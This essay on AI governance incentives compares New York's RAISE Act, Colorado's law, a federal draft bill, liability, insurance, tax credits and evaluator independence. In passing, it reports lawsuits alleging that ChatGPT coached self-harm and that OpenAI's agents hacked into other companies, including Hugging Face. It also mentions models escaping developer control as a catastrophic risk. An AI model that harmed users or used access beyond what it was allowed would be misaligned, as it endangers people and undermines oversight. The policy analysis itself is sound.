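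New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds but allows only 72 hours for an incident report. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) adds that the state's public records law will not apply to these reports. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised or escaping its developer's control.

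Large developers must register by January 1, 2027, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The bill legislators passed in June 2025 had set these limits at $10 million and $30 million. Anthropic spent about $3 million every 40 minutes on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a fine of that size is unlikely to persuade a leading developer to delay a valuable release. The threat of bad publicity or a court case may matter more. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes the state's new unit for enforcing the RAISE Act.

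### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required both developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment that results from an automated system. The state postponed the act and then, on May 14, 2026, repealed it before it took effect and replaced it with SB 26-189, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the new law as narrower but still significant for the systems it covers.

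Colorado's AI law covers systems that help make consequential decisions about people, such as those on jobs or loans. It is part of the state's Consumer Protection Act, which allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. That is small compared with the fines under some other AI laws, but an employer that unlawfully screened a thousand applicants could face up to $20 million in penalties if each applicant counted as a separate violation.

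Colorado's law comes closest of the four to regulating specialists alone. But even a weak version of it is unlikely to backfire, because the job applicants who would gain from fairer decisions don't buy the hiring software.

### The medical assistant in Munich and Albany

Suppose a hospital in Munich and another in Albany, New York, buy the same AI medical assistant. A specialist company with $10 million in revenue built the assistant on a larger developer's base model. That developer has billions of dollars in revenue and trained the model with 10²⁷ operations. In the EU, the assistant would probably count as high-risk because it is a medical device, so the specialist's duties would start in August 2028.

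Both laws give the developer a reason to test for catastrophes, but those tests are not aimed at drug doses. In the earlier example, clinical testing cost the specialist $2 million and saved it $1 million in lawsuits and lost contracts. The EU limits fines for small firms to the lower of the two maximums, here 3 percent of revenue, or $300,000. Even if the specialist were certain to pay that fine without testing, testing would save it only $1.3 million, which is still less than the tests cost. But a firm that cannot show that its product meets the requirements is barred from selling it in the EU, and losing that market could easily cost the specialist more than the remaining $700,000.

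In Albany, the specialist has no duty under the RAISE Act, no matter how many dosing errors its product makes. Even errors that killed 60 patients would not count as a catastrophic risk under the Act unless they happened in one of the ways it lists. The specialist would test the product only if federal medical device rules, its customers or the courts gave it a reason to.

The EU and New York also require different documentation. In the EU, the developer must tell the specialist about the model's limits, which could help the specialist test for likely mistakes, such as confusing adult and child doses. The developer has little reason to volunteer more than the minimum, because details about weaknesses may help competitors or people who sue it. New York requires documents about catastrophic risk, and the specialist gets other information only if it can negotiate for it.

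The EU rules also encourage developers to restrict use by contract. When a customer turns a general AI system into a high-risk one, the original supplier normally has to cooperate and hand over documentation, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A developer could therefore forbid medical use of its ordinary chatbot and charge more for a version that comes with the necessary documentation. New York's law gives developers no such benefit for banning medical use.

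Neither firm can do much to change its position relative to New York's thresholds, because the developer is far above both and the specialist is far below them. In the EU, being small doesn't exempt the specialist, but its assistant might no longer count as high-risk if the firm removed the dose recommendations and sold it as a search tool for published guidelines. That would make the product safer if doctors then worked out doses more carefully, but not if they used the search results the same way they had used the recommendations.

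### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a 269-page discussion draft of a federal law, days after President Trump ordered voluntary reviews of advanced models. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) borrows much from California, including the 10²⁶ threshold, the published frameworks and the 15-day deadline for incident reports. Its definition of an incident is broader than New York's. It includes any theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), while New York counts a theft only if it leads to death or injury.

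The main addition is an audit. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within a year of the law's passage and twice a year after that. The auditor would see unredacted records and check whether the developer obeyed the law and whether its precautions were good enough. It could not block a release, but it could refer violations to the attorney general, who could seek a court order and a fine of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, over a hundred times New York's maximum for a repeat offence.

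The test of whether precautions are "good enough" is weak. They pass if the model's expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. If a model had expected benefits of $100 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, its precautions would pass, because the expected damage is $50 billion. They would pass even if the developer could cut that chance to 0.1 percent for $1 billion. A stricter test would require the developer to take every precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

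Auditors would have mixed incentives. Developers would choose their auditors, which favours lenient ones. The Center would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, but victims of a catastrophe could sue the auditor only for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. The risk of losing their licence would therefore have to be auditors' main reason to be strict.

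The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model, a restriction known as federal preemption. States could still apply general laws, hear lawsuits and regulate how companies sell and use AI. A document from Trahan's office, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), lists laws that the federal law would replace, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and California's rule on disclosing training data. Colorado's law would probably survive because it concerns the use of AI.

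The headline of Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) therefore overstates the bill's effect. The article also reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as drawn from the draft. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act has become law.

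### One federal rule or several state rules

Supporters of a single rule want to avoid a patchwork of different rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that this argument appears in the FRONTIER Act's summary. Obernolte says developers need "clear rules of the road".

Differences between state laws are so far a small problem for the largest developers. New York's thresholds match California's, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually satisfy both states' reporting rules. Firms that sell or use AI for hiring and lending face more varied rules, but the draft leaves most of those rules alone.

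The argument will be stronger if state laws diverge. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for audits by state-licensed auditors and possible limits on computing power. If three states each licensed their own auditors, a developer might face three overlapping audits of the same model.

A state rule can also affect people who have no vote in that state. New York has about 6 percent of the US population, so its residents would bear only about 6 percent of the harm to users if one of its rules delayed a model nationwide. They would also receive only about 6 percent of the benefit if the rule prevented a national disaster. This mismatch is a good reason to decide such questions nationally, but it doesn't show whether state rules will be too strict or too lax.

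Opponents worry that Congress could replace state laws and then do little. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement that the draft would turn the current minimum into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts.

By Steinhauser's test, the draft does well on the largest developers and badly elsewhere. Its audits and daily fines go beyond anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and state attorneys general could help enforce them. But a laboratory with billions from investors and less than $50 million in revenue would have no duties under the draft, while California and New York would require it to publish model reports and disclose incidents.

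The draft would leave a similar gap for specialists that fine-tune models. It counts them as developers when blocking state laws, but its federal duties apply only above 10²⁶ operations. A state might therefore be unable to order a medical software company to test its fine-tuned model during development, and no federal duty would replace that order. The state could probably require evidence of testing before the company sold the product to hospitals, because the draft protects state laws on offering AI products. Courts would have to decide where to draw the line between development and sale.

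The draft also leaves a timing gap. It sets no later start date for its bar on state laws, so the bar would take effect at once, while developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. The bar and the audit requirement would both expire after three years, so the bar would last three years but the audits only about two. Congress could close most of these gaps by starting the bar only when the federal duties begin and applying it only to companies that have those duties.

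### How firms have responded

So far, most of the evidence concerns what companies have signed, published or opposed. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Anthropic already had a voluntary safety policy, so the framework is weak evidence that the law made the company more careful.

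In Colorado, businesses have tried to change or delay the rules. In a letter to the attorney general, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber objects that this statement isn't binding and gives firms nothing definite to plan around. The Chamber represents companies that would bear the costs, but it has a point about timing, since the state held its hearing on the draft rules only 67 days before they were due to take effect.

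xAI went further and sued in April 2026 over the original Colorado law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended as a result. Zweifel-Keegan, writing in late November, still gives January 1 as the date by which firms must comply.

None of this shows whether anyone tests more. The EU's delayed timetable may provide better evidence, because hiring software comes under the high-risk rules in December 2027 and AI in medical devices eight months later. If the rules increase testing, makers of hiring software should expand theirs first. The comparison will understate the effect if medical firms start early, which is likely, since hospitals may ask for the paperwork long before the law requires it.

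## Liability, insurance, taxes and subsidies

A government can also make companies pay for the harm they cause and let them decide how to avoid it. Suppose a developer of general-purpose AI could spend $30 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The expected harm, which is the damage multiplied by its probability, falls from $100 million to $50 million, so the precaution is worth $20 million more than it costs. A developer that is liable for all the damage saves $50 million in expected liability, so it takes the precaution.

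A developer that owns only $2 billion would not save enough to justify spending $30 million on the precaution. Its victims could win a $10 billion judgment but couldn't collect more than the company has, so the precaution reduces its expected losses by 0.5 percent of $2 billion, or $10 million. The developer would need at least $6 billion to lose for the precaution to be worth $30 million.

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders. As the economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), such a company takes too little care and has too little reason to avoid risky activities or buy liability insurance, because much of the loss would fall on other people.

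A lab with Anthropic's computing budget could perhaps pay $6 billion, but most specialists could not. In an essay for Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil imagined an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million per death, the damages would be $10 trillion, which no company could pay. Weil noted that once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

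### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil illustrated strict liability with a neighbour's pet tiger. If the tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour owes you compensation even if the cage was good. Weil wants courts to treat the development of the most advanced AI the same way.

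The $6 billion figure applies under strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway, so the precaution removes all of its expected liability instead of half. A developer with $3 billion at stake would then save $30 million, just enough to cover the cost. In theory, negligence therefore works better than strict liability for developers with between $3 billion and $6 billion at stake.

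That advantage depends on whether victims can prove that the developer should have taken the precaution. If they could prove it only half the time, the developer would again need to have $6 billion at stake. Proof may be difficult because the developer holds most of the records and knows about precautions that no court has heard of. Strict liability gives it a reason to take those precautions too.

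Strict liability also affects whether a company releases a model. Suppose the model still causes $50 million of expected harm with the precaution in place. If its benefits are only $40 million, releasing it does more harm than good, but a developer that took the precaution would not be liable for negligence. Under strict liability, a developer that could pay the full damages would not release it.

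Developers' incentives also depend on who has to pay for harm. A specialist company that earns $10 million a year from its medical assistant couldn't compensate hundreds of injured patients. If those patients could also collect from the developer of the general-purpose model the company uses, that developer would have a reason to check what its customers build, or to forbid medical use. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim against both the developers of AI systems and the companies that deploy them.

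### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two main gaps in American law: victims must prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, only within tight limits. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using punitive damages to charge developers for the risk of disasters too large to compensate. Because nobody could collect after such a disaster, courts would award the damages earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the risk.

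Suppose the weakness behind the possible $10 billion disaster also has a 10 percent chance of causing a $20 million accident, and the $30 million precaution halves both chances. The developer with $2 billion would bear only $20 million of the disaster's $100 million in expected harm. A court could charge it for the other $80 million by adding $800 million in punitive damages to the smaller accident, because a 10 percent chance of paying $800 million costs $80 million on average. The precaution would then reduce the developer's expected liability by $51 million, including $41 million from the smaller accident, so the developer would spend the $30 million.

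The court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has not happened. If the true chance were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the right award would be $80 million. The award would also be forty times the compensation, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional.

A more serious objection is that a developer might prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Suppose a $5 million patch stops the $20 million accidents but does nothing about the disaster. The developer would choose the patch, because the patch and the remaining liability would cost it $25 million, compared with $81 million for the precaution and its remaining liability. The public would lose the warning from small accidents and still be exposed to the disaster. In a discussion below *Tort Law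 Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted that this could happen and answered that punitive damages should be heaviest where preventing the smaller harm also tends to prevent the larger one. That is the right condition, but a court would need good technical evidence to apply it.

Other critics accept liability but want it to have a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it as a "gap-filler" until an agency can regulate advanced AI properly. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the core problem of harm to others. His method still needs a smaller, similar accident to happen before the catastrophe, because otherwise there is no earlier case in which to charge for it.

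### What compulsory insurance adds

A law could instead require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. Suppose the developer with $2 billion must buy $10 billion of cover. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is $100 million without the precaution and $50 million with it. Spending $30 million on the precaution saves the developer $50 million in premiums, so it does so even though it could not have paid the full damages.

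The developer would not buy this cover voluntarily, because going uninsured costs it an expected $20 million, whereas the precaution and the cheaper premium together cost $80 million. If the model isn't profitable enough to absorb the $80 million, the insurance requirement keeps it off the market. Weil's own plan includes compulsory insurance. Harvard College (2026) announced a February talk in which he would propose combining strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

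All this depends on whether the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. If it charges both $100 million, taking the precaution doesn't lower the developer's premium. The insurance also protects the $2 billion that the developer would otherwise have lost, so the developer has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance.

Car insurers can learn from millions of accidents, but an AI insurer may have no disasters to learn from. If a precaution cuts the annual chance of disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the chance of ten years without a disaster rises only from about 90 percent to about 95 percent. Ten such years would therefore provide very little evidence about whether the precaution worked, and the insurer would have to judge it by inspecting the company.

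Losses may also occur at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and has less than a 1 in 500 chance of paying more than $20 million. But if all the hospitals use the same AI model and the same fault causes every claim, the insurer has a 99 percent chance of paying nothing and a 1 percent chance of paying $1 billion. The expected payout is the same, but the insurer needs to hold far more capital.

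Insurers have been more willing to cover ordinary AI errors than large losses. In spring 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pay for losses when a business's AI tool performs worse than expected. That November, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by an AI supplier that led to thousands of claims at once. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available.

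The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the amount much lower. At most, that would pay for 3 percent of the $10 billion disaster in the example. A law that required $10 billion of cover might therefore work as a ban, unless the government or a pool of developers shared the loss.

### Developers who are too optimistic

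A developer rich enough to pay any judgment may still take too much risk if it underestimates the danger. Suppose a release would earn $100 million, and the public puts the chance of a $20 billion disaster at 1 percent. The expected harm is $200 million, so the public would prefer no release. The developer thinks the chance is 0.2 percent, so it expects to pay $40 million in damages and goes ahead.

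*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that sells an AI product to some or all of *N* households over two periods. Each additional user adds to a harm that everyone suffers, but nobody knows how large the harm is. The developer can sell to a few users first, learn from the results and then decide whether to release the product fully.

Without regulation, the developer counts only the harm to itself, although *N* households are also harmed. A charge equal to the households' actual losses corrects this if the developer and the public have the same expectations. If they don't, the developer overestimates the net benefit of each sale by (*N* + 1)(E_s − E_d), where E_s and E_d are the public's and the developer's estimates of the harm that one more user does to each of the *N* + 1 parties. The developer pays the charge only after the damage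 occurs, so the charge doesn't deter a developer that doesn't expect the damage.

A charge before release works better, because the regulator can base it on its own estimate. In the example, a charge of $200 million would stop the release. But the advance charge that would produce the right amount of early testing depends on the developer's private beliefs. An optimistic developer wants to test on too many people, so it should pay more. If the regulator asked developers what they believed, developers would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

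Guerreiro and colleagues found that mandatory testing followed by an approval decision gives the best outcome in their model. If the harm is uncertain enough, the regulator first limits the number of test users. After seeing the results, it either allows a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. The best number of test users is

µ₁ = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ.

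Here κ is the number of users needed to be sure of learning something, and α, between 0 and 1, describes how the chance of learning grows with the size of the test. Λ is the expected value of what the test could reveal divided by the cost of exposing one more user. If α is one half, doubling Λ quadruples the size of the best test. A developer's Λ is higher than the regulator's, and even a modest gap between them could lead the developer to run a much larger test than the public would want.

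This solution doesn't use liability, and it also works when developers can't pay for all the harm. However, the model assumes that the public shares the regulator's beliefs, and it uses those beliefs to evaluate the outcome. An overly pessimistic regulator would block useful products. The model also assumes that a developer can undo an early release, which isn't possible when anyone can download the AI model. Approval also doesn't compensate people whom an approved product later injures, so there would still be a reason to let them sue.

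### The states' suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in state court. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also blame the company for AI agents that hacked into other companies' systems. Florida had sued in June, and Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* notes that its claims included public nuisance. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), although opposition to federal AI rules has come largely from Republicans.

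The October suits rely on consumer protection laws. The states say OpenAI misled people into believing that it tested ChatGPT adequately. A state can usually win such a case by proving that the company deceived consumers, without tracing each injury to a particular answer. This makes the cases easier to bring, but it also lets a company protect itself either by making the product safer or by promising less.

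OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. Fortune reports that all the allegations may concern events before August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media has said some of the new protections don't work as intended. Florida sued two months before the teen version appeared, so the suits may already have influenced OpenAI, but the timing alone can't show that.

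The eight states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some of their demands would also restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge who granted that request would in effect create an approval requirement for one company. That requirement would have little to do with the injuries to teenagers that make up much of the case.

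OpenAI responded that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". It has a commercial reason to want this, because a penalty on one company alone helps its rivals, as in the two-lab race. Meta was in a similar position in August, when it agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement required only Meta to make changes, and Meta soon urged its competitors to make similar ones. The OpenAI cases may still make other AI companies more careful, since a state that wins against one developer can sue the next.

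### The dispute over a liability exemption

Some proposals would instead limit developers' liability. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes SB 3444, a bill that OpenAI supported. The bill would protect a developer from liability for an incident that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion of property damage, if the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI said its approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology.

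Under this bill, the $30 million precaution would save a developer nothing unless skipping it counted as reckless. The developer could owe more for an accident that did $900 million of damage than for one that did $10 billion. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible", and Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent and recklessness are not the usual standard for highly dangerous activities.

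The Trump administration has also supported some limits on liability. In March 2026, a White House framework recommended that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models (Tran 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). This limit would apply to some of the gravest risks, such as a terrorist using a model to design a weapon. It could also weaken the states' claims that ChatGPT helped users plan attacks, though probably not their claims about suicide.

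By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was presenting liability as the administration's answer to AI risk. He told a House committee that the labs were asking for an exemption from liability and should not get one. He said "the best way to guarantee safety" is to make creators liable for what they build (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

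His description of what the labs wanted was only partly right. OpenAI had supported the Illinois bill, but Amodei had just asked for a narrow waiver from competition law so that companies could discuss safety with each other. A developer with such a waiver could still have to pay the victims of an accident.

Bessent repeated his position a week later, using the example of a lab employee who sees a 10 percent chance of human extinction. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he told CNBC the labs "can slow down any time they want to". He is right that an exemption would remove a reason to be careful. But liability works worst for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or pay. His argument fits the July incident much better, when OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and he held OpenAI's management responsible, because a victim could sue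 and the developer could afford to pay.

### Tax credits and government purchasing

A government can pay for safety instead of charging for harm. In the running example, the developer with $2 billion gains $10 million from a precaution that costs $30 million, so it needs a subsidy of at least $20 million. The subsidy would be a good use of public money because it would prevent $50 million of expected harm. A 20 percent tax credit would be worth only $6 million, too little to change the developer's decision.

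*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) says that AI labs spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making systems powerful as on making them safe. It proposes a tax credit for safety research and another for customers who buy secure AI products. The government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety projects. Unlike most safety rules, a credit would not disadvantage American developers against Chinese ones.

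*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) compares the research credit to the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for developing treatments for rare diseases. Drug companies already had money, but the credit changed what they spent it on, and hundreds of such drugs later won approval. Arbel thinks AI labs need a similar incentive. He says that OpenAI promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured but gave it only 1 or 2 percent. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because clinical trials show whether an orphan drug works, and there is no equally reliable test for safety research.

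The buyers' credit might cut the cost of using a certified model by 10 percent. Foreign developers could also qualify, so the credit might influence companies that American regulators can't reach. Arbel notes that Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives. The credit would have less effect where a competing model is free to download, because customers would still pay 90 percent of the price of a closed model.

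Arbel suggests giving companies with strong safety records priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data. The reward would come through extra sales, so a developer that makes 10 cents of profit per dollar of sales would need $200 million of extra business to cover a $20 million precaution. This could work for a company that sells heavily to the government, but it would barely affect one whose customers are mostly consumers. Officials could also use the preference to favour companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

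Arbel cites federal programmes that recognise safe workplaces as evidence that rewards work. Sites in one such programme have injury rates about 50 percent below their industry averages. But workplaces that are already safe are the most likely to apply, so much of that difference may have existed before they joined.

Subsidies have two further drawbacks. First, they pay for work that companies would have done anyway. If a developer already spends $100 million on safety and a 20 percent credit persuades it to spend $110 million, the government pays $22 million for $10 million of extra work. A credit that covered only spending above the previous level would cost $2 million. Second, unlike strict liability, a subsidy doesn't discourage a developer from releasing a product whose harm exceeds its benefits.

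### How firms could relabel ordinary work

A company could also collect a credit by relabeling work it already does. Suppose a developer spends $500 million a year on reducing factual errors because customers pay more for accurate answers. If it classifies that work as safety research, a 20 percent credit gives it $100 million and the public gets nothing new. The developer could do the same with training a model to follow instructions or protecting it from theft, since both make the model safer and easier to sell. Test scores may not separate safety research from ordinary product development either, because, as Arbel acknowledges, many safety benchmarks improve as models become more capable.

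Arbel replies that labs already have strong reasons to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially since discovery would damage their reputations. This addresses the fear that a company would spend safety money on making models more powerful, but not the simpler problem of relabelling. A company could collect the subsidy by classifying research it already does as safety work, at the cost of some accounting. Arbel proposes audits, and the credit would depend heavily on them.

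Companies have relabelled expenses to claim other tax incentives. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a policy that gave large tax cuts to firms whose research spending passed a threshold. They estimated that relabelled expenses made up about 24 percent of reported research spending. The share could be smaller under a credit that rises gradually with spending, because firms would have no threshold to reach. But "safety" is probably harder to define than "research", which would make relabelling easier.

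Paying for results instead of spending would make it harder for developers to collect subsidies by relabeling existing work as safety research. The government could reward a developer for lowering the rate at which its model helps with a dangerous task, measured on tests the developer has not seen. That would suit known problems better than basic research, whose results may take years to appear. For research supported by a tax credit, an auditor could compare staff assignments and computing records from before and after the credit began. If reported safety spending doubled while the same people ran the same experiments, the company would have only relabeled work it was already doing.

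## Testing and disclosure, and what buyers and users can reward

Liability and subsidies directly change what a developer gains or loses from safety work, while testing and disclosure work by informing its customers. If customers can tell which product is safer and are willing to pay more for it, the extra revenue can cover the cost of the safety work.

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows what can happen when only sellers know how good their products are. Its main example is used cars, but the reasoning also applies to AI. Suppose a safe model costs 16 to supply and is worth 20 to a buyer, while an unsafe one costs 8 and is worth 10. If buyers could tell them apart and paid full value, a developer would earn 4 on the safe model and 2 on the unsafe one, so it would make the safe one.

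If buyers can't tell safe models from unsafe ones and expect half of all models to be safe, they will offer the average value of 15. That doesn't cover the cost of a safe model, so safe models leave the market. Once buyers realize that only unsafe models remain, they offer 10, and each sale produces a gain of 2 instead of 4. More trusting buyers would only delay this. If they expected 80 percent of models to be safe, they would offer 18, and a safe model would earn 2. But an unsafe model sold at the same price would earn 10, so every developer would have a reason to switch.

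A trusted certificate lets the developer of a safe model charge 20 again. Its profit is then 4 minus the cost of the certificate, compared with 2 for an unsafe model, so the safe model is more profitable if the certificate costs less than 2.

The test behind the certificate also has to be accurate. Suppose the test costs 1 and safe models always pass, so a safe model earns its developer 3. A developer with an unsafe model could also apply, since a model that passes by mistake sells for 20 instead of 10. If the test wrongly passes one unsafe model in five, applying with an unsafe model also earns 3 on average. If the error rate is higher, an unsafe model earns more on average than a safe one.

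### Why a certificate doesn't protect outsiders

In Akerlof's market, the buyer suffers if the product is bad. Suppose two models are each worth 20 to the buyer, but only one has safeguards against helping someone make a biological weapon. The model with safeguards costs 16 to supply and the other costs 14. Leaving out the safeguards causes an expected harm of 5 to people who have no part in the sale.

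Even a free and perfectly accurate certificate wouldn't give the developer a financial reason to add safeguards in this example. Buyers would know exactly which model they were getting and would still pay 20 for either, so the developer would earn 6 without safeguards and 4 with them. Some buyers might pay extra for a model that refuses fewer requests. Including the harm to outsiders, the net benefit is 1 without safeguards and 4 with them.

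The certificate becomes useful if a court or regulator acts on it. If buyers had to pay for the harm, they would offer only 15 for the model without safeguards, and its developer would earn 1. If a disaster would be too large for anyone to pay for, a government would have to use the test result to restrict the model.

Hospital patients are somewhere in between. They don't buy the medical assistant. The hospital does, and it may face malpractice claims if the assistant gives wrong doses. A published error rate would therefore influence the hospital's choice, though less than if the hospital bore all the harm.

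### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A third-party evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Even if every evaluator is honest, letting the developer choose can defeat the test. Suppose each evaluator charges 1 and wrongly passes 15 percent of unsafe models. With a single attempt, an unsafe model earns 2.5 on average, less than the 3 from a certified safe one. But if the developer can keep trying new evaluators and publish only the first pass, it needs an average of 6.7 attempts and ends up with 5.3. (This assumes that the evaluators make their mistakes independently.)

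Anthropic (2026) calls this "evaluator shopping" in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal published in June alongside Amodei's essay. It suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, at least when the stakes are high. The government or a common industry fund could pay the evaluators, who might have to wait before taking a job at a company they had examined.

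Evidence from pollution auditing supports these ideas. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues described an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

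The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered. It is also easier to repeat a pollution reading than to check a judgment about whether a model might escape human control.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology thinks the government could do the testing itself. Khan points out that private assessors make sense when there is too much work for an agency, but that only about five developers are at the frontier. Government testers would not depend on developers for fees, and they could work closely with classified information about weapons. But an agency would have to recruit from those same developers, which pay more, and some recruits might hope to return. Khan therefore wants conflict-of-interest rules for government testers too.

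### What becomes public

Publishing every result would stop developers from hiding failures. Anthropic proposes that evaluators see the unredacted version of a developer's risk report and publish a review of it, including whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they disagree with the developer's overall risk estimate. Evaluators would have to protect trade secrets but could otherwise criticize the company freely. Anthropic is already giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's.

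Khan found a weakness in a rival proposal that OpenAI published on June 2. Under that plan, a developer writes its own safety framework, reports on its own compliance and decides what to black out. An independent auditor checks whether the developer followed the framework, but not whether the public report is complete. Khan would require the developer to give a regulator the full report, and someone other than the developer would settle disputes over redactions.

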